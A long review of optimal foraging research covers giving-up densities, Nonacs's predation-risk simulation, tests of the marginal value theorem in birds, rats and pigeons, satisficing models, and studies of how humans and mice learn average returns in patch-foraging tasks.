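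Most work with Brown's rule relies on the giving-up density, because weighing leftover seeds is far easier than measuring a harvest rate. For his 1988 paper, Brown set out aluminium trays for four species of seed-eating rodent in Arizona, each tray holding three grams of millet mixed into three litres of sifted soil. Footprints showed which species had visited. The amount of millet left differed between species, and between trays under bushes and trays in the open.

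The amount of food an animal leaves behind doesn't by itself show why it quit. Kohlmann and Risenhoover (1996), in *Using artificial food patches to evaluate habitat quality for granivorous birds*, put trays with five grams of sorghum seed in small enclosures, each holding four northern bobwhites, a kind of quail. On average, the birds left 0.32 grams per tray when they had no other food, 1.23 grams when 200 grams of crushed corn was scattered around the enclosure, and about 2.9 grams when 400 grams was scattered. In a second experiment, the birds left 0.67 grams in open trays and 0.27 grams in trays under the cover of piled cattail, although no predator could reach them in either place.

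Kohlmann and Risenhoover attribute the first result to the missed opportunity to feed elsewhere. That is plausible, but birds surrounded by corn were probably also fuller, and a fuller bird should quit earlier under the same rule. So a bird that leaves seed in a tray may have gone to eat corn, or it may have eaten enough. The gerbil experiment is more informative on this point because it also recorded foraging time and total harvest.

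### A simulated forager that can starve or be killed

Brown's rule expresses danger and hunger as amounts of food, whereas Nonacs's simulation represents them directly, with foragers that die if they run out of energy or meet a predator. The foragers' behaviour is state-dependent, meaning the best choice for a forager changes with its energy reserves.

Each patch in the simulation has 20 hiding places. Rich patches start with 12 prey, medium ones with 8 and poor ones with 4, and all three types are equally common. At each time step, the forager searches one hiding place at random, possibly one it has already emptied. Each prey item provides 5 units of energy, and staying alive uses 1 unit per step. The forager can hold up to 50 units and starves at 0.

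In the standard version of the simulation, predators wait in ambush in some patches. A forager has a 10% chance of being killed in its first step in a patch. This chance falls by about 18% with each further step, because the longer the forager goes without being attacked, the less likely a predator is to be hiding there. Moving to another patch takes no time, but it uses an extra unit of energy and carries a 5% chance of death.

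Nonacs found the best behaviour by working backwards through 250 time steps. The computer first calculated whether staying or leaving was better at the last step, for every combination of reserves, prey remaining and time already spent in the patch. It used those answers to solve the step before, and so on until going back further no longer changed the best choice. Nonacs then simulated 20,000 foragers that followed this strategy and compared their success with that of foragers that maximized their rate of energy intake, as the theorem prescribes.

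Under the best strategy, a forager stays in a patch longer than the theorem predicts, even when little food remains, because a patch that has proved safe is less risky than a new one. The forager has about a 42% chance of dying if it moves to a new patch and spends ten steps there, but only about a 6% chance if it stays ten more steps in a patch where it has already spent ten.

In Nonacs's model, foragers following the marginal value theorem achieved only 21% of the fitness of those using the best strategy when the goal was simply to survive, 78% when it was to feed offspring, and 45% when it was to find mates. A rule that favours patches with the lowest ratio of predation risk to energy gain did only somewhat better in the survival case, at 32%. When Nonacs made the danger the same at every step and removed the added danger of travel, foragers following the theorem reached 98%.

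A 10% chance of death on arriving in a patch is very severe and exaggerates how badly the theorem would perform for most animals. But foragers that followed the theorem still reached only 75% of the best survival fitness when Nonacs cut all the risks to a tenth of their original values. The model's prediction of longer stays also matches Nonacs's survey of earlier tests, in which animals stayed too long more often than they left early. A satisficing model by Carmel and Ben-Haim also predicts long stays, so Nonacs's model is not the only possible explanation.

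### Reserves below the maximum

The simulated animals also stored less energy than they could have. Those trying to survive settled at about 38 units out of 50, and across the three goals, average reserves were 15–25% below those of animals that followed the theorem. The shortfall came from taking fewer risks to get food. Staying light to escape predators played no part, because fat carried no penalty in the simulation. An animal with low reserves has to move on when its patch runs out, whatever the danger, but one with plenty can stay and live partly off its reserves while picking up the few prey that remain.

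When Nonacs raised the maximum reserve to 60, the foragers settled at 46 instead of 38, and the level stayed at roughly three-quarters of the maximum at other settings too. Other modellers dispute whether danger alone can keep reserves below the maximum. John McNamara, Alasdair Houston and colleagues found that animals should stay below it only if being heavy is a disadvantage in itself, and they warned that rounding errors or an arbitrary maximum can produce a false appearance of restraint. Nonacs used more precise arithmetic to avoid the rounding problem and argued that the result is not an artefact because the level stays in the same proportion to the maximum. Even if that is right, how much an animal stores depends partly on its capacity.

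Animals with large reserves generally left less food behind in Nonacs's simulation, whereas under Brown's rule a well-fed animal should leave more. The results differ because Brown's forager can stop feeding to escape danger, while the forager in the standard simulation has nowhere to hide and is safest in a patch where it has already spent a long time.

Nonacs therefore added a refuge with no food and no predators, for foragers whose only goal was to survive. They spent 0.5% of their time there in the standard version and 4.9% when travel carried no added danger. But this rose to 48% when the danger was the same at every step, as it might be with predators that roam widely. An old patch was then no safer than a new one, so an animal with good reserves did better to stop foraging and hide. Cutting the danger from 5% to 1% per step barely changed the time spent in the refuge. Nonacs suggests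 that desert rodents might respond to rattlesnakes by staying longer in each patch, and to owls by spending more time in their refuges.

This version is the closest to the theorem's assumptions. Without a refuge, animals that followed the theorem did almost as well as those using the best strategy. When the animals could stop foraging, they did so about half the time.

### What makes the animals stop

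Low reserves don't always mean that an animal gathers little. In Nonacs's model, foragers feeding offspring settled at reserves of only about 8 units out of 50 because they gave most of their food to their young. Ydenberg and colleagues call this provisioning and distinguish it from feeding oneself. An animal can deliver far more food than it could digest, and if it is storing food, there may be no effective limit on how much it collects.

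A provisioning animal has to eat enough to fuel its own work. If it gains four times as much energy as it uses while feeding itself, it can devote at most three-quarters of the energy it can spend in a day to deliveries. Ydenberg and colleagues cite evidence that male kestrels routinely reach the limit of sustainable effort while supplying their broods. A bird at that limit stops because its body can do no more, although another delivery might still be valuable.

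In the other models, the animal is still optimizing when it stops foraging. It stops because food has become less valuable, or more dangerous or time-consuming to get. Food beyond the requirement is worth nothing to the quota forager, and an animal with a full gut can't use more that day. Under Brown's rule, food keeps some value, but eventually not enough to justify the danger and the lost time. Nonacs's foragers stop for a similar reason when they have a refuge and their reserves are good.

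A stopping point of Brown's kind can disappear if the costs fall. The intermediate forager in the example stopped after 246 minutes, when danger and missed rest outweighed the food. If those costs were a tenth as large, it would stop only after gathering about 2,700 units. The original habitat yields only 2,035 units in a day, so the animal would forage for all 480 minutes.

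## Tests of when animals leave a patch

The marginal value theorem predicts that animals will stay longer in each patch when journeys between patches are longer. It also predicts exactly when they will leave. Animals' behavior has matched the first, qualitative prediction much more reliably than the second, quantitative one. When animals don't leave at the predicted time, they usually leave later.

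### Great tits and starlings

In 1977 the biologist R. J. Cowie published an early quantitative test with great tits in an aviary. The patches were artificial trees that all started with the same amount of food, and Cowie varied the time and energy it took to move between them. Carmel and Ben-Haim (2005), in *Info-Gap Robust-Satisficing Model of Foraging Behavior*, report that the average stay was close to the prediction in five experiments and 20–50% longer than predicted in seven. In the worked example with 100-unit patches and five-minute journeys, errors of this size would reduce a forager's intake by only about 1–5%.

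In a 1984 field experiment, Alejandro Kacelnik trained starlings that were raising chicks to fetch mealworms from a dispenser that made them wait longer for each successive worm. He varied the travel time by changing the distance between the dispenser and the nest. The birds took more worms per visit when the journey was longer. They carried most of the worms to their chicks, so they probably did not leave because they were full.

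Biologists disagree about how well this experiment fits the theorem. Cuthill and colleagues, including Kacelnik, write that the theorem accurately predicted the average number of worms per visit. Nonacs emphasizes that visit lengths varied widely, that the birds overstayed more often than they left early, and that the best predictions came from assuming that parents maximize energy for chick growth. Both descriptions can be true, because an average can be close to the prediction even when many individual visits are not.

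Untrained starlings also stay longer after longer journeys. Angerbjörn, Hammarskiöld and Hynge (1984), in *Effects of distance in central place foraging in Starlings*, posted one observer at the nest and another at the feeding places, and found that the time per visit increased with distance. They did not determine how much food the birds brought back, so they could test only the direction of the effect.

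When the caged starlings faced short and long journeys in random order, Cuthill and colleagues detected no influence of any journey before the latest one on when the birds left a patch. The birds did adjust to the latest journey, but by less than they should have if they had treated it as typical of the habitat.

In *Starlings (Sturnus vulgaris) exploiting patches*, Cuthill and two colleagues (1994) instead kept the journey the same for long periods and then changed it. The birds took about six rounds of travelling and feeding to settle into a new pattern. While actively foraging, they took close to the rate-maximizing number of helpings per visit, and by Nonacs's count 11 of the 12 birds matched the theorem's prediction.

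The two starling studies conflict less than they seem to. When journeys vary at random, the average of the earlier journeys a bird remembers stays about the same, so only the latest journey has a visible effect. Cuthill and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out a weak influence from earlier journeys.

### Rats and pigeons

Gancarz, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Reward maximization assessed using a sequential patch depletion task*, ran a much larger test, with 1,794 rats from a genetically varied laboratory population. Each thirsty rat could get water from two holes in the walls of a chamber. The first helping at a hole was 150 microlitres. Each further helping was 20% smaller than the last and came at least four seconds after it. A rat that switched holes had to wait through a delay, which stood in for travel, and then received 150 microlitres again. The delay was constant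 within a session and ranged from zero to 24 seconds across sessions.

The researchers calculated the best time to switch by dividing the water from a visit by the time the visit took, including the delay. With a six-second delay, taking one helping yields 25 microlitres a second, taking two yields 27 and taking three yields about 26, so the rat should switch after two. The same formula gives the other numbers of helpings in this table:

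| Delay (seconds) | Best number of helpings | Rats' average stay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Too long, by the widest margin |
| 6 | 2 | Too long |
| 12 | 4 | About right |
| 18 | 5 | Too short |
| 24 | 5 | Too short |

The rats stayed longer as the delay increased, as the theorem predicts, but they adjusted too little. One reason may be that small errors made little difference, since with delays of 12 seconds or more, one helping too many or too few lowers their rate of intake by less than 3%. This can't explain their behavior in the sessions without a delay, when they could have had a full helping every time they switched. Gancarz and colleagues suggest that the effort of changing holes may have discouraged the rats from switching, or that the helpings came so close together that the rats were slow to notice them shrinking.

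Hidalgo-Gadea and colleagues tested 12 pigeons in an enclosed arena two metres wide, and nine were willing to forage. The arena had two platforms, each with 30 covered holes that held one pea apiece. The researchers started with both platforms on the ground, then raised one by 75 centimetres, and finally raised both. Six cameras tracked each bird in three dimensions, which let the researchers detect individual pecks and estimate the chance that a bird would leave at any given moment.

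Birds stayed longer on the raised platforms. When both platforms were raised, a bird was about 20% less likely to leave at any moment than when both were on the ground. When only one was raised, a bird on it was about 83% less likely to leave. Birds also stayed longer after travelling further to reach a platform, much as the starlings did.

Hidalgo-Gadea and colleagues consider these results consistent with the theorem, but they acknowledge that their design breaks some of its assumptions because the birds had only two patches and returned to them repeatedly.

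When only one platform was raised, birds were far less likely to leave it than the lower one. This is also hard to explain by travel cost alone, because a bird going back and forth makes the same round trip wherever it starts, so it should leave both platforms at the same marginal rate. The researchers note that height may have made the birds feel safer. The raised platform also had less room to move about, so birds often stepped off and came straight back, which the researchers counted as a single visit.

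### Nonacs's survey

Nonacs collected quantitative tests of the theorem published between 1977 and 1995, on animals ranging from wasps to gibbons. In 26 studies it was possible to compare the animals' average behaviour with the prediction:

| Average behaviour | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Stayed too long | 19 |
| Stayed too long and left too early about equally | 2 |
| Left too early | 2 |
| Matched the prediction | 3 |

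In 23 of the 26 studies, the animals' behavior did not match the quantitative prediction, and in 19 of those they mostly stayed longer than predicted. In another seven studies, the results could not have matched the prediction, but Nonacs could not determine whether the animals stayed too long or left too early. These seven include the experiment in which caged starlings responded to their latest journey, and one in which tree sparrows spent the same average time in patches of five different qualities.

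If animals were equally likely to err in either direction, at least 19 of the 21 one-sided results would point the same way only about once in 4,500 surveys. This assumes the studies are independent, but some research groups contributed several, so the true odds are probably less extreme. Even so, chance is a poor explanation, and Nonacs concluded that the theorem leaves out something fundamental.

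The errors in the 19 studies vary widely in size. Horned lizards stayed only slightly too long on average, while some fruit flies stayed up to 25 times longer than predicted. Bluegill sunfish overstayed by 4% to 157%. Nonacs did not check the assumptions and calculations behind each prediction, so some of the apparent overstaying may come from researchers' mistakes. The evidence for leaving early is also weak, consisting of the dung flies and a study of bumblebee queens whose stays did not differ significantly from the prediction.

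### Why animals might overstay

In Nonacs's simulation, foragers stayed longer than the theorem predicts because moving to a new patch was dangerous. Laboratory animals also overstay, even though, as Carmel and Ben-Haim point out, experimenters generally kept them safe from predators. Danger could still be the explanation if animals evolved rules for when to leave a patch in dangerous habitats and follow them even in a safe cage. But Nonacs concedes that most reports of these tests don't describe the danger the animals faced or how hungry they were, so the idea is hard to check against the survey.

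Two studies suggest that hunger makes animals leave sooner. In an experiment Alan Kamil and colleagues published in 1993, blue jays searched patches that were either empty or held one food item. The jays stayed too long in the empty patches, and feeding them beforehand made them stay even longer. The pigeons that were further below their normal weight pecked faster and were more likely to leave a platform at any given moment, but Hidalgo-Gadea and colleagues urge caution because the birds' weights were fairly similar.

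Nonacs takes the jay result as evidence against the idea that the birds overstayed because they underestimated their habitat. A bird that expects little food elsewhere should stay longer, but a recent meal should, if anything, make the habitat seem richer and so make the bird leave sooner. The result also counts against the view that jays leave when they have had enough, because a jay that left for that reason should also leave sooner after a meal. A fed jay may instead stay longer because it is in less of a hurry.

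Extra food had the opposite effect on gerbils and bobwhites, which left more seed behind. The jay experiment measured how long the birds kept searching an empty patch, whereas the other two measured how much the animals ate.

Some overstaying may be sampling, since an animal that doesn't know how good a patch is has to spend time there to find out. A parasitoid wasp, which lays its eggs in other insects, stayed too long in poor patches at first, but less so with experience. Sampling is a less convincing explanation for birds that overstay in empty patches. A fully informed bird would leave an empty patch at once, so any prediction that it stays already allows for some sampling. Even with that allowance, downy woodpeckers inspected too many holes on average, and in a similar test 15 of 16 starlings stayed too long.

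Animals may also overstay because they can't judge the best time to leave exactly, and staying too long reduces their intake less than leaving too early. In the worked example, always leaving 40% too early reduces a forager's intake by about 6.5%, roughly twice the loss from always staying 40% too long. If evolution or learning can set the length of a stay only roughly, it is better to set it too long.

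This argument applies only to consistent mistakes. If a forager's stays vary at random from one visit to the next, the best average stay can be longer or shorter than the stay the theorem predicts. For example, if a forager is equally likely to leave at any moment, its best average stay with five-minute journeys is about 7.1 minutes, compared with 8.6 for a forager with perfect timing. With 60-minute journeys, its best average stay is about 24.5 minutes, compared with 22.2 with perfect timing.

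Another possible reason that animals overstay is impatience. Some researchers think they undervalue delayed food, as people may do when they take a small payment now over a larger one later. The rats' behavior is hard to explain this way, because they overstayed most when there was no delay and left early when the delays were long. Gancarz and colleagues also calculated standard measures of impatience from the rats' choices and found them only modestly related to how long the rats stayed.

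Finally, an animal may be doing something other than feeding. Nonacs suggests that gibbons in fruit trees may have been patrolling their territories, which could explain why their feeding did not fit the theorem. A bird that preens in a patch for five minutes appears to overstay if the researcher times its visit, but not if the researcher counts the items it eats. Cuthill's close match came from counting items during active foraging, so some of the overstaying in studies that timed visits could be time spent on other activities.

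These explanations are compatible, and the surveyed studies rarely distinguish between them. Nearly all the explanations concern an animal that delays its move to the next patch. Only the last involves an animal doing something other than foraging, and even then it stays in the patch.

### Overstaying to secure a minimum

Carmel and Ben-Haim object that biologists tend to rescue the theorem by adding a new factor whenever it fails. They propose that animals satisfice, meaning they choose an option that meets a minimum requirement rather than the best one. The economist Herbert Simon introduced this idea in the 1950s. Critics had complained that it gave no testable predictions in biology, so Carmel and Ben-Haim built a model that gives them.

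Their forager has t minutes left to forage and can either stay in its patch or move to another. It estimates that it will gain g₀ units a minute if it stays and g₁ if it moves, and the journey costs c units of energy. A forager that maximizes its expected gain should move when

g₁t − c > g₀t

This is a simplified version of the theorem, in which the journey takes a negligible part of the remaining time.

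The satisficing forager needs at least M units to survive, and it doesn't know how wrong its estimates may be. It therefore looks for the option that can tolerate the largest error and still provide M. If both rates could fall short of the estimates by the same fraction, the largest shortfall it can tolerate is

- 1 − M/(g₀t) if it stays
- 1 − (M + c)/(g₁t) if it moves

Carmel and Ben-Haim call this fraction the robustness of each option. The forager chooses the more robust option, even if it expects less food there.

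Suppose that the current patch yields 3 units a minute, other patches yield 4, the journey uses 20 units and 100 minutes remain. A rate maximizer moves, because it should gain 380 units by moving and 300 by staying. A satisficer chooses the option that can withstand the larger shortfall in yield and still meet its need. If it needs 40 units, it stays, because it can tolerate a shortfall of 86.7% by staying but only 85% by moving. If it needs 100 units, it moves, because it can tolerate 70% by moving but only 66.7% by staying. It stays only if it needs less than 60 units.

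This is because the journey is certain to use up 20 units, while the food at the end of it is uncertain. If both patches turn out to be very poor, a forager that stayed has at least saved those 20 units. When its needs are modest, only an outcome this bad could leave it short. But the protection is small in this example, because the forager gives up 80 expected units to tolerate a shortfall less than two percentage points larger.

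The satisficer also leaves eventually, as the patch runs down. In the example, the rate maximizer leaves when its intake falls to 3.8 units a minute. A satisficer that needs 200 units leaves at about 3.6, and one that needs 40 leaves at about 2.7. The satisficing model therefore predicts that animals with smaller needs will stay longer, which fits the fed jays and the heavier pigeons. Nonacs's simulation makes a similar prediction for animals with large reserves, so the jay and pigeon results don't favour either model.

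Carmel and Ben-Haim's model and the simplified theorem make different predictions only when the current patch is worse than average, plenty of time remains and the animal's needs are low. They argue that most experiments meet these conditions, because sessions were long, some animals had unlimited food and water, others were at 80–90% of their normal weight, and no study reported a death. This is weak evidence that needs were low, since an animal that has lost a fifth of its weight may need food badly. Carmel and Ben-Haim acknowledge that they could not measure the minimum requirement, so they could predict that animals would overstay but not by how much.

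In 19 of the 26 studies counted, animals stayed longer than the theorem predicts. Their behavior matched the theorem in four studies and contradicted both models in three. In those three, the animals either left too early, or stayed too long in poor patches and too briefly in rich ones.

The recount shares 24 of its 26 studies with Nonacs's, so it doesn't independently support Nonacs's count of 19. Carmel and Ben-Haim left out the seven studies without a clear direction, Kacelnik's starlings because they thought there were too few data, and the bumblebee queens because they found the results equivocal. They added one study of pigeons and one of sunfish, both of which showed overstaying, and counted the horned lizards as matching the theorem. Both counts reach 19 only because these changes cancel out.

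Carmel and Ben-Haim conclude that most of the evidence supports satisficing over the theorem. The evidence counts against exact rate maximization, but it also fits any other model that predicts longer stays, including models with danger or consistent timing errors. A stronger test would vary how much an animal needs and check whether its leaving rate changes by the predicted amount. The satisficing model also still involves optimization, since Carmel and Ben-Haim describe it as a trade-off between energy and robustness and accept that more energy is better than less.

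The satisficing forager in Carmel and Ben-Haim's model keeps foraging after it has enough. They state that the choice is "not to quit foraging in favor of another activity" but to move to a different foraging area. Whether it stays or moves, the forager spends all the remaining time foraging. In the example, the forager that needs 40 units would have them after about 13 minutes in the current patch, but unlike a quota forager, it has no rule for stopping then. It also takes more from each patch than a rate maximizer would, so satisficing animals should leave less food behind.

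### Hungry animals and short sessions

The experiments provide good evidence that animals adjust how long they stay in a patch to how hard the next one is to reach. Starlings did so in cages and in the field, and rats and pigeons did so under very different conditions. When an animal takes more from a patch because the next one is harder to reach, its behaviour fits a forager that moves its effort to where the return is better, not one that stops at a fixed amount per patch.

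Few of these experiments could have shown an animal deciding to stop foraging altogether. Experimenters often keep animals hungry or thirsty so that they will work for rewards. The pigeons in the 3D tracking study were at 85–90% of their normal weight, and on weekdays the rats could drink outside the experiment only for the 30 minutes right after the test. Such an animal probably values the next reward highly, so even if it has a limit, the experiment may end before the animal reaches it.

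Each rat's session ended after 10 minutes or five millilitres of water, whichever came first. The researchers' formula implies that an ideal rat would reach five millilitres in under seven minutes even with the longest delay, so a higher rate would shorten its session without giving it more water. The experiment could therefore measure how efficiently the rats collected water, but not how much they would have collected without the cap.

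The starlings that lived in their experimental cages are an exception, because they could pace themselves through the day, and the three that Cuthill and colleagues watched spent much of their time on things other than feeding. The pigeons could also leave the platforms, where they spent 51% of the first 10 minutes but only 25% of the last 10. By the end they had eaten nearly all the peas, so they may have stopped because they had eaten enough or because there was little left to find.

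Researchers also leave out the times when an animal was most likely to stop for the day, which is reasonable in a test of the theorem. Gancarz and colleagues excluded the last visit of each session because the session's end had cut it short. Some earlier studies of jays and starlings left out the last hour of foraging, and Cuthill's close match applies only to periods of active foraging.

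## How animals and people learn the average return

To follow the marginal value theorem exactly, a forager has to know the average rate of return in its habitat. A newly arrived animal can only estimate this rate from how much it has collected and how long that took. The way it makes this estimate may explain some of the overstaying that Nonacs found in tests on animals.

### A running average

The simplest estimate of the average return is everything the forager has collected divided by all the time it has spent, including travel. Harhen, Budiono and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Inference in Complex Environments Improves From Childhood to Adulthood*, use this estimate to analyze a game about digging for gems. They multiply it by the time one dig takes to get the opportunity cost of digging once more. The estimate responds more slowly to change as foraging time accumulates. After an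 hour of foraging, five bad minutes hardly change it, even if the habitat has become permanently poorer.

A running average can give more weight to recent experience. Cremer, Kalbe and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the roles of dopamine and noradrenaline in the exploration-exploitation tradeoff*, fitted one to the choices of people picking apples from virtual trees. After each action, the estimate moves part of the way towards the rate the forager has just experienced:

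new ρ = ρ + [1 − (1 − α)^τ] × (r/τ − ρ)

Here ρ is the estimated average rate, r is the reward from the latest action and τ is the time that action took. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the forager revises its estimate.

Suppose the estimate is 2 apples a second, α is 0.02, and the forager picks 9 apples in three seconds. That is 3 apples a second, 1 more than the estimate. The part in square brackets is 1 − 0.98³, or about 0.059, so the new estimate is 2.06. The forager then decides whether to pick from the same tree again. If each harvest is 12% smaller than the last, the next one should bring 7.9 apples. Three seconds at the average rate would bring only 6.2, so the forager should stay.

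The forager gets no apples while travelling, so its estimate of the average return falls. Six seconds of travel would lower the estimate from 2.06 to 1.82 apples per second, and 12 seconds would lower it to 1.62. At those rates, three seconds are worth 5.5 apples after the short journey and 4.8 after the long one, so the forager will accept a poorer tree after the long journey. It therefore stays longer, as the theorem predicts, without calculating the best time to leave.

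The learning rate also determines how much a forager relies on older experience. Half the weight in its estimate of the average return comes from the last 34 seconds when α is 0.02, and from roughly the last six minutes when α is 0.002. The caged starlings that responded only to their latest journey behaved like foragers with a high learning rate.

Cremer and colleagues don't assume that people apply the rule perfectly. In their model, the chance of staying is

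P(stay) = 1 / (1 + e^(−c − β(κr − ρh)))

where κr is the next expected harvest, ρh is what the same time is worth on average, β is how strongly the difference affects the choice, and c is a constant bias. When the two values are equal, a player with no bias stays half the time, and one with a bias of 1 stays 73% of the time. The bias can describe overstaying, but it doesn't explain it. There is good evidence for the element of chance. *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats* reports that both species varied widely in when they left, in a way that fits partly random decisions.

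### People in virtual orchards

Sara Constantino and Nathaniel Daw developed the orchard task for *Learning the opportunity cost of time in a patch-foraging task* (2015). The player either picks from the current tree, which yields fewer apples each time, or waits to reach a new one. *PET-measured human dopamine synthesis capacity and receptor availability predict trading rewards*, a later study, reused the task with four environments. Reaching a new tree took 6 or 12 seconds, and each harvest was 6% or 12% smaller than the last. New trees were unlimited, each environment lasted six and a half minutes, and players received money for their apples.

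Constantino and Daw's players broadly followed the best policy but tended to stay at each tree too long, according to *Human foraging strategies flexibly adapt to resource distribution and time constraints* (Simonelli, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2025).

In Cremer and colleagues' version, 69 people played four seven-minute blocks, with trees that differed in how many apples they held and how quickly their harvests shrank. The researchers calculated that players would do best to leave a tree when its harvest fell to 6.7 apples if journeys between trees took six seconds, or to 5.67 if they took 12. Before the game, some players took amisulpride, which blocks certain dopamine receptors, some took propranolol, which blocks certain noradrenaline receptors, and the rest took a placebo. Amisulpride made people's choices more sensitive to harvest size, depletion speed and journey length, while propranolol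 made people rely less on value. The results suggest that dopamine and noradrenaline both affect how people weigh the quantities in the theorem, but each group had only 22 to 24 people, so the study needs repeating.

### Learning what kinds of patch exist

A single average works well when patches are alike, but when they come in several types, a forager may do better to learn the types and recognize which one it is in. Harhen and Bornstein (2022), in *Humans adapt their foraging strategies and computations to environment complexity*, tested whether people do this in a game about mining on planets. Rich planets ran down slowly, poor ones quickly and neutral ones at a rate in between. Nobody told the players that planets differed. Each new planet had an 80% chance of being the same type as the last.

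Harhen and Bornstein recruited 198 people online and analysed data from 116 of them. They excluded the others for failing checks on attention or understanding, or for unusually long or short stays. The players overstayed on average, but the effect was detectable only on poor and neutral planets, not on rich ones. They overstayed less in the last two of the five six-minute blocks than in the first two.

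To explain this, Harhen and Bornstein propose that players sort planets into types as they go. Before a player has seen how a new planet runs down, the chance that it belongs to a known type is

n / (N + a)

where n is the number of planets already assigned to that type, N is the number visited so far, and a reflects how varied the player expects the planets to be. The chance of a new type is a / (N + a). Suppose that a is 0.8 and that a player has put six planets in one group and four in another. The next planet then has a 56% chance of belonging to the first group, a 37% chance of belonging to the second and a 7% chance of being something new. Each dig changes these odds. If a is zero, the player never forms a second group.

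The typical yields in the 2026 version of the game show why the grouping matters. The first dig brought about 100 gems, and each later dig brought about 80% of the previous one on a rich planet, 50% on a neutral planet and 20% on a poor one. Suppose the time for one dig is worth 33 gems on average. A player who recognizes a rich planet should leave after five digs, because the sixth would bring just under 33 gems. A player who treats all planets as neutral gets 64 gems from the third dig on the same planet, expects only 32 from the fourth, and leaves two digs too early.

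In the second part of the explanation, players overstay because they are unsure what kind of planet they are on and so discount the value of leaving. On a neutral planet, a player who has just dug up 50 gems expects 25 from the next dig and should leave, because the average is 33. But if uncertainty makes the player discount that average by 30%, to 23, the player digs again.

This model predicted players' stays better than two models without types, one of which learned only the average rate and a single rate of depletion. In the fitted model, 76% of players had a value of the parameter *a* high enough to form several groups reliably, and 93% discounted more when they were less certain. The journal version, *Overharvesting in human patch foraging reflects rational structure learning and adaptive planning* (2023), concludes that overstaying can result from rational inference.

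Some of the overstaying may be sampling. In the example, a player needs the second dig to recognize a planet's type, but on a poor planet that dig brings only 20 gems and already counts as overstaying.

Harhen and colleagues gave the shorter, simpler 2026 version of the task to 252 people aged 8 to 25. On average, players overstayed by 0.81 digs per planet: about 1.3 on neutral planets, 0.9 on rich ones and 0.7 on poor ones. Unlike in the earlier experiment, they overstayed on rich planets too. As before, they overstayed less with practice.

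Younger players left sooner and came closer to the theorem's prediction. But the fitted models suggest that they left early because they lumped all the planets together, which made them expect rich planets to run down faster than they did. A forager can therefore come close to the best leaving time even if it understands its habitat less well.

### Mice and unpredictable rewards

Webb, Steffan and colleagues (2025), in *Foraging animals use dynamic Bayesian updating to model meta-uncertainty in environment representations*, studied when eight mice left patches with irregular rewards. The patches were two ports at the ends of a track. Drops of sugar water came less often the longer a mouse stayed at a port, and leaving made the other port fully productive again. The track was one or four metres long, and each day the ports depleted at one of four speeds.

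In about 28 sessions per mouse with fairly regular rewards, the mice stayed longer when ports ran down more slowly and when the track was longer. The correlation was 0.50 for depletion but only 0.10 for track length. Webb and colleagues also compared five ways of predicting how long a mouse would stay:

| Prediction | Typical error (seconds) |
|---|---|
| The mouse's own average stay | 4.88 |
| Leave after a fixed time without a reward | 5.86 |
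| Leave after a fixed number of rewards | 6.57 |
| The theorem, with the true values for the habitat | 4.90 |
| The theorem, with values fitted to the mouse's behavior | 4.10 |

When the researchers used the true values for the habitat, the theorem's predictions were no more accurate than assuming that a mouse would stay for its usual time. The predictions improved when the researchers allowed the mouse's estimates of those values to be wrong, although a model fitted to the stays has an advantage in predicting them. The fitted values implied that the mice underestimated how fast the ports ran down, which would explain why they overstayed most when depletion was fast.

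Changes from one visit to the next are more direct evidence of learning. For each visit, Webb and colleagues estimated the current reward rate from the timing of the drops and compared the estimate with the true rate. When a lucky run made a port look better than it was, the mouse tended to stay longer. The correlation was 0.52, compared with 0.18 in shuffled data, and was nearly as high (0.49) when the researchers made the rewards much less regular.

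In these irregular sessions, the most successful model used Bayesian updating, which combines an earlier expectation with new evidence, weighting each by its reliability. That earlier expectation changed as the mouse gained experience of the habitat. So the mice's behavior fit a version of the theorem in which the forager acts on its current beliefs, which may be wrong.

### How depletion affects learning

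*Resource depletion accelerates rate learning but not composition learning in patch foraging* (Kilpatrick and El Hady, 2026) shows mathematically that depletion can help a forager learn. In the model, each item the forager finds lowers the rate of finding the next by a fixed amount. Suppose one patch starts with 10 items and another with 20. After the forager has found five, the average wait for the next has doubled in the first patch but grown by only a third in the second. The forager can therefore use the lengthening waits to infer how rich the patch was at the start. It could learn this starting rate up to about three times faster than in patches that never ran down, though the advantage disappeared when the starting rate was low.

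Depletion does not help a forager learn what share of the patches are rich, because each patch is one example however long the forager stays. If 40% of patches are rich and the forager classifies every one correctly, its estimate will typically be off by about 10 percentage points after 24 patches. Halving that error takes 96 patches in total.

In the model, a forager that wants to learn this share should therefore leave rich patches earlier than one that only wants food. If all patches are alike and the forager wants to learn their starting rate, it should stay longer than the food seeker and nearly empty each one. In Harhen and Bornstein's account, however, players' uncertainty about the types of planet makes them stay longer, so they see fewer planets in a session of fixed length and learn the types more slowly.

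Kilpatrick and El Hady also consider a fixed set of patches that refill. A forager that maximizes its intake settles into a circuit of rich patches, and if they refill fast enough it may never visit the others. It has stopped looking for new sources but gathers as much as before.

People behave somewhat similarly when they can choose where to go next. Hall-McMaster, Dayan and Schuck (2021), in *Control over patch encounters changes foraging behavior*, had people revisit a limited number of sites that refilled at different speeds. When people could choose among the sites, they visited the fast-refilling ones more often, left sites while more reward remained, and earned more. The model that best explained when they left included both the average rate and the rewards available at the other sites.

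### Less time and poorer alternatives

Simonelli and colleagues varied both the time available and the quality of the alternatives. In their video game, 34 people steered an astronaut around four areas, each with five boxes of coins. In the order people opened them, the boxes held 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 coins in a rich area and 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 in a poor area. Either all four areas were rich or only two were. A free sensor showed which layout applied but not where the rich areas were. Each of the 40 rounds lasted 25 or 50 seconds, and the clock ran only inside the areas.

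With more time, people opened about five more boxes per round and visited more areas. They also took more boxes from the first area and accepted fewer coins per box. People opened more boxes in a rich first area when some of the other areas were poor than when all were rich. The first area was the same in both cases, so the difference came from what they could expect elsewhere. Simonelli and colleagues also ruled out a fixed threshold, because the number of coins people took before leaving changed with the conditions.

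The theorem doesn't apply directly to a game with a deadline, so the researchers compared people with a simulated player that worked out the best total for the time available. With practice, people moved faster, collected more coins and took fewer boxes from the first area, which the researchers interpret as less overstaying.

### Monkeys and the threshold for leaving

In *Neuronal basis of sequential foraging decisions in a patchy environment* (2011), Hayden, Pearson and Platt reported a possible neural basis for deciding whether to stay in a patch or leave it. They recorded single neurons in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, near the front of the brain, while macaques repeatedly chose between staying in a patch with shrinking rewards and leaving for a new one. The neurons fired at each decision to stay, and their activity tracked the relative value of leaving.

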